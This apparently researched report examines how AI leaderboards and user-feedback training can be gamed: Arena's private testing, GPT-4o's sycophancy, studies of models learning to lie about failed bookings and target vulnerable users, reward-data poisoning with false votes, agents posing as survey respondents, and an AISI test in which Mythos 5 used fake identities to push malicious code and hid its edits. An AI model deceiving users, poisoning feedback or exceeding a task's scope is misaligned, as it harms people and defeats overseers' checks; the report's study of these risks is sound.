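The dispute is partly about what counts as a stated policy. LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models, but in its reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several versions. That statement appears in the policy LMArena updated on 27 May 2025, after the paper came out. A developer reading the earlier rules could easily have missed that this was allowed.

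The evidence of favouritism is weaker. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. The labs may not have known that private testing was an option, but they may also have had few models to test. The paper describes no case in which LMArena turned a developer away.

### Unequal votes and data

Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere went from one test version to three, the share of Arena's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

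Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data, Google 19.2%, and all fully open-source models together 8.9%. LMArena put the share for open models at 40.9% and said the researchers' figure left out models such as Llama, which people can download but only under more restrictive licences. The paper counts those models separately, at 29.7%. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models count as open.

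They also disagreed about how often LMArena showed each company's models. In the researchers' sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles on their busiest day, while no model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI exceeded 3.5%. These are the highest of many daily figures, each based on 100 to 200 battles, so they exaggerate the usual gap, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, as its policy stated.

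To find out whether Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures. The copy trained with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. It scored slightly lower than the first copy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 65.9% compared to 66.5%.

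The paper calls this a 112% gain, but LMArena pointed out that an AI model, rather than people, had judged the answers. ArenaHard results usually track the real leaderboard closely, but they may not for a model trained on Arena data, which could learn habits that the AI judge rates more highly than people do. The experiment makes it likely that the data helps on Arena's kind of prompt, but it can't show how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

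The researchers also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's old results still affect the scores of models it once faced, even though they may no longer reflect how it would perform if the mix of prompts has changed. In a simulation with four invented models, removing one halfway through changed how the other three ranked. LMArena agreed to publish a list of retired models.

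### The rules since the dispute

Under Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, developers may still test several versions privately. Arena sends them the results, and they can withdraw a version before it has enough votes for a stable score. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

Meta's experimental model could not have stayed on the leaderboard under these rules. Arena lists a model only if the public can use it, or if it is available to chat with on Arena and due for release within two weeks. In the second case, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

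The policy doesn't describe any routine check for differences, so a false confirmation could go unnoticed for a while. Identical models can also behave differently if they have different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The April policy lets the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, which the developer could use to ask for a chattier style. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apparently a later version of the policy, no longer mentions this choice.

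Arena deals with lucky scores by labelling them. In May 2025, its policy was to mark a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that had been tested anonymously. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify a number.

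How well this works depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose a model's 3,000 test votes overstate its score by 13 points. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to them, the score is still nearly eight points too high, and after 27,000 fresh votes it is about one point too high. Discarding the test votes would remove the error. Arena has discarded early votes at least once. In July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes cast since the start of that month. It didn't give a reason, and the policy doesn't require it to do this for other models.

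Fresh votes also arrive after attention to a score has peaked. Meta included its score of 1,417 in the launch announcement, and a developer today could do the same with a preliminary score.

Collecting more votes would not remove the advantage of choosing the version that voters really do like best. Singh and colleagues proposed limiting the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time, and publishing every score, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. In the table's last column, testing three versions instead of 27 cuts the expected gain from 42 points to 18. A developer could get round a limit on simultaneous tests by running one batch after another, so the total would need a limit too. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts a developer had made, but it might discourage developers from testing unfinished models on Arena, where people can find faults before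 release.

Arena now gives less weight to battles involving models that appear often, which stops unequal exposure from biasing the scores. But this doesn't change who receives the data, so a company that tests more versions can still learn more about what voters ask and which answers they prefer.

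## User ratings that feed back into training

Training on users' ratings can go wrong even if every rating is honest. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which involved no manipulation of the ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company had changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

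In that account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May said the update combined several changes, including a new reward for thumbs-up clicks, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, so the thumbs-up reward may not be the only cause.

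An invented example shows how a second reward can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while a signal based on users' clicks gives them 6 and 9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 7.4. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by the same margin. The users' ratings are the same in both cases, so the change in the result comes entirely from the developer's weighting.

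OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem partly because none of them measured flattery. The trial with a small group of users was also poorly suited to finding it. If training had taught the model to win approval, users in the trial would probably approve of it too.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability could block a release even if users liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the risk that sincere ratings will reward flattery, but they would do less against false ratings, because a determined manipulator could also volunteer or keep submitting false ratings for months.

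### What a thumbs-up measures

Other developers have had trouble with the same signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in public use, describes a model trained to predict users' thumbs-up clicks. Its predictions agreed fairly well with those of a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, but had several biases. Users often didn't react to a useful clarifying question and then liked the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, which made thanks and good wishes look valuable.

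The share of positive clicks also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score an answer by recognising the activity and ignoring the answer's quality. After an experimental version failed, the developers stopped using the predictor as a direct training target. They kept it as one of several scores for ranking sample answers, and trained the model on the best ones. A bias in the predictor can still affect the ranking, but the model has less opportunity to exploit it.

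Users also approve of failures that they can't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's work that simulated users seemed to like. In one test, users could see the conversation but not the database the model was supposed to update. A separate program classified their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that users had thanked the model for. In a shopping test, where users knew what the model had bought, four out of five models trained with an improved version of the program stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, then declined slowly because the program accepted too few examples.

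Written reactions have similar problems. Liu and colleagues found that training a model to repeat praised answers and avoid criticised ones could make it worse. Using the content of complaints to write better answers helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Models that learn whom to please

Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback could produce behavior much worse than flattery. The researchers repeatedly trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

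In another setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful plans, such as returning to drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when those who rewarded encouragement made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training produces this because a model can get more positive ratings by treating users differently. Suppose 98 users out of 100 like sensible advice and two like encouragement. A model that treats everyone alike gets at most 98 thumbs-up, by always being sensible, while one that can tell the two groups apart gets 100. Nobody has to ask for the behaviour, as with Byrd's trading program, which learned to bias its own posts.

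The pattern is hard to detect. With 2% of users in the vulnerable group, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Those tests use general questions, and the harmful behaviour appeared only with certain users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced harm in several settings and stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

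The users were simulated, and the researchers accept that some of the settings were unrealistic. The models were small by today's standards, though the problem also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model. The argument about targeting does not depend on a model's size, and a more capable model would probably be better at telling users apart. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

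### Votes cast to mislead

Early research on false ratings assumed a powerful attacker. In Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues' *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker could write both the answers and the judgements and add them to a public training set. One of the two training sets studied used Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes as preferences. The attacker aimed to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light.

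False comparisons made up between 1% and 5% of the data. The reward model learned to score the planted kind of answer above good ordinary ones in about 80–95% of cases. Its accuracy on honest comparisons did not drop, though a drop might have exposed the attack. After three rounds of training, the attack had worked for 18 of 24 combinations of target and tone. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In most of the cases with a positive tone, the trained language model mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its answers, so somebody would surely have noticed.

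In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by someone who, like an ordinary chatbot user, could submit prompts and votes but couldn't write the model's answers. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, including 200 from the attacker. The attacker voted for false answers that the model had produced.

One falsehood concerned an imaginary animal called a wag. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement over the true one in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. With two options, 50% would mean no preference, so at 65% the model leaned towards the falsehood. False financial headlines rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

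The number of false votes mattered more than their share. With 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to push it back. If this also holds for much larger datasets, a popular chatbot's millions of honest ratings would give it little protection.

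However, the attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the wag and the headlines, even 2,000 false votes out of 5,000 had no clear effect. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, false statements appeared in 16% of answers. The exception was insecure programming, where with the original 200 false votes the model left out an important security check in 60% of the programs it wrote. The model already knew how to write code both ways, so the votes only had to change which way it usually chose, whereas for the wag they had to make it abandon something it had got right.

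The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate likes and dislikes. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable, but they are far below the 51–65% in the main experiments.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. It describes two models trained on pairs of answers, 10% of which were planted to make the models hostile towards AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the planted pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their replies to new prompts. Two years after *Best-of-Venom*, attackers need less access than researchers once assumed, but it is still easier to train a model to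 prefer a falsehood than to get it to write one itself.

The number of votes needed to attack a real chatbot is also unclear. All 100 votes in the experiment were used in training. If a developer trained on a random 1% of its users' ratings, an attacker would need to cast about 10,000 votes to get 100 of them included. Other reward signals, such as one for accuracy, would also penalize a false claim about share prices, though they might not penalize a security flaw in a program that runs correctly.

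### Discarding raters who disagree

In 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website and collected 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions over about three months. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used them to train a reward model after removing people whose ratings looked unreliable. The filter works as follows:

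1. Divide the ratings into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Train a reference model on the remaining parts and have it predict the ratings in the part set aside.
3. Repeat this until every rating has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
4. For each user, work out how often the predictions disagree with the ratings.
5. If that share is above a chosen limit, discard all the user's ratings.

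With a limit of 30%, for example, someone who disagrees with the reference model on four ratings out of ten loses all ten.

The filter raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82%. Training on 22,928 judgements from paid workers instead gave 88.8%, so better data helped far more than filtering. But accuracy meant agreement with paid workers, which favoured the model trained on their judgements. The workers considered 46% of the chatbot messages that users had marked as inappropriate to be good. Some of those users were probably careless or joking, and others may have noticed something the workers missed.

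Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced the filter in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* and tested it on messages that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They made half of the simulated users dishonest and measured the error rate of a program trained on the labels. One kind of dishonest user reversed 80% of labels. Another sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and labelled them all safe.

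| Filter | Everyone honest | Half reverse most labels | Half mark unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove the worst users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Score each label and its author together | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The second filter did best against users who reversed labels, but only 54% of what it removed should have been removed. When everyone was honest, it slightly increased the error rate. All three filters made matters worse against users who marked unsafe messages as safe. The experiments used only about 200 training messages at a time, so the exact figures may not apply to a large service.

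The third filter is less likely to discard labels from honest people who occasionally disagree with the reference model. It scores each label on how well it fits the model's prediction, then averages that score with the mean score of the same person's other labels. If the two count equally, a label that scores 0.3 rises to 0.6 when the person's other labels average 0.9, but stays at 0.3 when they also average 0.3.

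A filter that discards users who often disagree with a reference model's predicted ratings will also discard users who disagree often and for good reason. Suppose nurses make up 1% of users and mark down confident answers that give outdated doses. Other users like these answers, so the reference model predicts approval. If the nurses mostly rate medical answers, they will disagree with the model most of the time, and the filter will discard the only people who noticed the error.

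Meanwhile, a group of liars might pass the filter. If nobody else has rated answers about wags, the reference model learns about wags only from the attacker's votes, so its output would match those votes. The filter works best against people who contradict a large, well-informed majority, but manipulators can choose subjects without one.

### Limits on each user's influence

Capping how many of each person's ratings enter training doesn't require judging whether anyone is right. As with the limits on Arena votes, how well the cap works depends on how much fake accounts cost.

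A cap also reduces the influence of some honest groups more than others. Suppose 30 blind users each report 50 answers that their screen readers can't handle, while 100,000 other people give one rating each. A cap of five ratings per person would reduce the blind users' total from 1,500 to 150 and wouldn't remove anyone else's ratings. A developer could apply the cap separately to each topic or type of fault, but this would also give a manipulator more votes.

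### Rules that make lying pointless

A different approach is to combine ratings so that people gain nothing by exaggerating. A simple average doesn't achieve this. Suppose five raters score how cautious a model should be from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which average 6. The rater who wants 3 can claim to want 0, which lowers the average to 5.4, closer to the 3 they want.

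The median, or middle value, is also 6, and it stays at 6 if that person claims 0. Exaggerating therefore doesn't help them, because they can change the median only by claiming a number above 6, which would move the model further from what they want.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended this idea to training on pairwise choices. They proved that, under one existing method, a single dishonest rater could in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But any method that removes every incentive to lie also does badly in the worst case, achieving at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit with k raters, or a tenth with ten raters.

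According to a classic theorem about voting, a rule that nobody can gain by manipulating must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. The first can go badly if everyone else disagrees with that person, and the second if nobody likes either option.

One method tolerates a small incentive for raters to lie because this allows better results. It uses each rater's choices to estimate how much that person values various features of an answer, with a margin of error. It takes the median for each feature across raters, then chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. If each rater makes n comparisons and there are d features, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in line with √(d/n), so making four times as many comparisons would roughly halve it.

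This approach suits a small panel better than a crowd. The average Arena user has cast far too few votes to show what they value. The possible loss in quality also includes a term that grows with the number of raters, so adding people who each give a few ratings can weaken the guarantee. The proof also assumes that a developer can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for language models because, for example, more cautious answers are often longer.

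A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three raters out of ten give plain formatting an importance of 10, because they depend on it, and the other seven give it 0, the average is 3 but the median is 0. The three raters' needs have no effect on the result, even though accommodating them might do the others no harm. The same property limits a manipulator, whose fake accounts can't push the median outside the range of honest opinion unless they are in the majority, in which case the manipulator can set it anywhere.

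### What developers disclose

Meta published more about BlenderBot's ratings than OpenAI has about ChatGPT's. Xu and colleagues gave the number of reactions, described the filter and reported how much it helped. Meta also released conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to share them, so other researchers could check the results. *CharacterFlywheel* explains which user signals its developers tried and why they stopped training on them directly.

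OpenAI did not say in either account how much weight it gave to clicks, how many people they came from, or whether it screened those people for manipulation. It is also unclear how new this use of clicks was. In the first account, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of shaping the model's behaviour, but in the second it said the update introduced an additional reward based on them. The GPT-5.6 system card mentions information from users, but this doesn't establish whether clicks still affect the reward.

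Developers have a good reason to keep some of this secret. If a developer published the limit at which its filter discards a user, a manipulator would know how many honest-looking ratings to mix in with the false ones. The number of people behind the ratings, or the results of a test with planted false votes, would be safer to publish and more useful to outsiders. Hillel and colleagues told major AI companies about their attack but could test it only on downloadable models, without whatever safeguards those companies use.

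## AI agents posing as many people

Someone who wants to rig a leaderboard or corrupt a reward model may need thousands of actions that appear to come from different people. Hiring real people is slow, and any of them might reveal the scheme. An AI agent that can pass for a person would remove much of that delay and risk. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well agents pass for people in paid surveys and online debates. In July 2026, an agent in a government safety test created fake people without being asked to.

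### A program that answers surveys

Survey companies pay panels of people small sums to answer questions online, and AI developers find some of their paid raters in a similar way. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program he built to complete surveys on its own. For each survey, he gave it an invented person to play, with an age, education, income and home state. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, chose the answers and kept a record of earlier ones to stay consistent. When the invented person was over 65, for example, the program reported having children but spending no time at their sports matches.

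Survey companies use attention checks, such as a question with an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood tested the program on 20 of these checks, using 300 invented people for each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Other checks use tasks that are easy for an AI model but hard for most people, such as writing code in Fortran, an old programming language. The program declined 97.7% of those. It was less convincing on general knowledge, correctly naming 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers too many for a typical person.

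He then added an instruction to favour one party but still report the invented person's party accurately. Support for the Republican candidate in the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democrat one. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents barely changed, so a pollster checking for too many Republicans would have found nothing odd.

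A small number of false answers can change who leads a poll of a close race. Suppose 768 of 1,600 people polled choose candidate A and 752 choose B. A leads by one percentage point, but 17 false answers for B would put B ahead. Westwood calculated that changing the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign would have taken between 10 and 52 false answers, depending on the poll. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

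Running the program costs about five cents per survey. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) applies that price to the false answers, so 52 of them would cost $2.60. But a manipulator would also need accounts on the panel, and the survey company would have to pick those accounts for the poll. If a panel has 100,000 members and a poll takes 1,600 at random, each account has a 1.6% chance of being picked, so getting 17 false answers into the poll would take about 1,000 fake members. Arena has no such selection step, because visitors choose when to vote.

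To save time, Westwood had the language model produce most of the answers directly, without the part of the program that types and clicks on a web page. So although the 99.8% figure shows that the answers were convincing, it doesn't show that the program would have fooled a survey company watching its behaviour.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood never tested his program inside a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's devices and behaviour over many surveys. Their objection is sound, although one of them works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is less convincing, because his manuscript says he released the code that generates the answers and kept back only the scripts that submit them.

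### How many survey-takers are machines

People started using language models for paid online tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a 2024 study that Westwood cites, 34.3% of participants recruited through Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a more recent pilot study, also on Prolific, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question.

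Most of these people were getting help with their own answers, so each account still belonged to one person. But if 100 paid raters ask the same chatbot which of two answers is better, the developer could mistake something closer to one opinion for 100 independent ones.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how many respondents are AI agents. The researchers put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person to find out how often real people fail. Several tests were useless because many people failed them. The researchers kept the five that caught AI agents and rarely flagged a person. These checked typing patterns, superhuman abilities, whether a respondent followed instructions that only software could read, and a bot score from Google. The table shows how many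 respondents failed at least one of the five.

| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard (Mechanical Turk) | 100 | 41.0% |

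If every agent and 2.4% of people fail, agents made up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the Mechanical Turk sample. The Prolific result is close enough to the in-person one that chance could explain the difference. These estimates may be too high because people at home can look up answers or paste text, which people sitting with a researcher don't do.

An earlier study found fewer suspected AI responses overall. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific had an interest in a low figure, since it paid for the study and built the detection tool. Both studies found large differences between companies, so a developer's choice of supplier probably matters a lot.

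Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe most of the people behind these agents as participants hoping to earn a few dollars by having an agent do their work. They aren't trying to change any result, so this isn't manipulation as defined here, but it can still bias the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the suspected agents' ratings averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for everyone else. Removing them lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average.

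An agent built by someone who knows the tests is much harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could avoid detection. Six agents whose designers had not seen the survey were detected every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, although its designer didn't try to beat Google's bot score. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

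The researchers think such agents are unlikely to be common, because their owners would lose money. That loss is a much weaker deterrent to someone who wants to change the result than to someone who wants the dollar. The 17 false answers in the polling example would cost $106 at that price, plus the accounts.

### The experiment on Reddit

Surveys measure whether an agent can pass as a person to a computer or a researcher. A University of Zurich team tested whether agents could pass as people in conversation, and whether they could change anyone's mind. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members. One user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view, so the forum already had a measure of persuasion.

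Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used 13 accounts to post more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that language models had written them. Some comments responded only to the post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, sex, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier messages. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had already won deltas.

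In a draft summary, the researchers reported that personalised comments won a delta about 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those in the forum's own style 9%. The figure for ordinary users was about 3%. Personalisation therefore seems to have added very little, with most of the advantage coming from the model's ordinary writing. The comparison with ordinary users rather favours the models, since many people on a forum write short comments with little effort. The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected AI was writing the accounts' comments.

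The accounts posed as people with made-up personal histories, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not agreed to take part in research. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, then complained to the university and made the matter public the next month. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders can't check the results in detail.

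The experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about false crowds, because it measured the effect of individual comments and did not test what happens when a dozen fake accounts agree with one another in front of the same reader. The more useful finding for AI oversight may be that the accounts took part for four months in a forum full of people looking for weak arguments and, according to the researchers, nobody there recognised them as AI.

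### Agents that work as a group

One person running 50 fake accounts by hand has to remember what each has said and avoid repeating phrases. The promoters of CTRL Group's shares, for example, posted hundreds of identical comments. A language model can give each account its own history and style at almost no extra cost, so checks for copied text would probably catch fewer fake-account campaigns.

AI agents may need little planning to coordinate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network in which some agents were instructed to run a campaign promoting a political message. These agents amplified one another and settled on similar arguments. Telling them only which other accounts were on their side produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss a strategy and vote on it.

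That coordination can also help defenders detect the accounts. A site with access to all of them can notice if they promote each other unusually often or become active at the same times, even when each account looks normal. Votes alone provide less evidence, because a pairwise vote has no writing style or replies. The site would have to rely on prompts, timing and connections.

### Fake accounts that nobody asked for

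The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, came across a group of fake accounts in its own work in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation.

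AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, the volunteers who review proposed changes, and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

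The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. It stopped the tests within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions. It gave them open internet access, switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. As with Byrd's trading program, deception appeared because it seemed to help with the goal.

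Agents in different runs helped one another, even though the runs were supposed to be independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts. After a site bans one agent, another may therefore use the accounts that agent created.

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic regarded the behaviour as a severe case of overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

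The model might be excused if it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulated environment to find out whether it did. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the clearest case. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

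According to AISI (2026), newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but were more likely to remark that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test might still create fake accounts in ordinary use.

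AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and it has searched about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests for more cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The incident shows that a capable agent can come up with the tactic by itself, including the idea that several voices are more persuasive than one, but it doesn't show how often agents would do this with their usual safeguards on.

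The fake accounts failed because the maintainer could judge the code by reading it, regardless of how many people seemed to support it. Leaderboard operators can't check votes this way.

### Puzzles and bot scores

Many websites try to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six services and got past four CAPTCHAs, according to iTnews.

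AI models solve some types of puzzle much more reliably than others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models on 18 types. The models reliably solved puzzles that involved recognising something, such as an animal, at about the same cost and speed as a person. They did badly when they had to count objects in a cluttered picture or click on an exact spot. When the researchers added counting and precise positions to an animal puzzle, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at these tasks.

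The number of attempts a site allows also matters. If a model solves a puzzle 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. If it solves the puzzle 5% of the time, that chance is 14%. A puzzle is therefore not much use on a site that allows retries unless models fail it nearly every time.

Manipulators without a capable model of their own can pay a company to solve the puzzles. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such services on web pages set up for the study. The services got past the puzzle-based checks every time, at a price of 10 cents to $5 per thousand puzzles. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving a model from fifth place to fourth on Arena took 18,000 interactions. Requiring a puzzle before each one would add about $2 to $90 to the attacker's costs.

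The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, succeeding only 23% of the time on average. This check shows no puzzle. It gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the visitor is to be human, and the website decides what score to accept. Ousat and colleagues found that about 36,000 popular websites used at least one of four major bot checks. reCAPTCHA v3 was the most common, appearing on two-thirds of those sites.

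For AI agents, success depended largely on whether the check already trusted the browser and account they were using. Once an agent had this trust, it passed, and the check added no measurable cost to further attempts. The trust also carried over from one agent to another. Ousat and colleagues argue that this weakness is hard to remove because attackers can also obtain any sign of trust that ordinary people can easily get.

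Bot scores still catch some agents, but they seem to add little to other tests. When Zhang and colleagues added reCAPTCHA to their four best tests, the share of respondents flagged rose by at most three percentage points on any platform. They recommend using several different tests and changing them often, because the only agent that escaped detection every time was the one whose designer knew the tests in advance. This advice would suit a voting site too, though it conflicts with the openness that lets outsiders check how a leaderboard works.

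### Checking who is behind an account

If puzzles cost almost nothing to pass and bot scores depend on the account, the main obstacle is the price of an account. Arena's login and rate limits depend on that price being high, but accounts are cheap on many sites. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most research platforms ask for very little proof that a participant is human.

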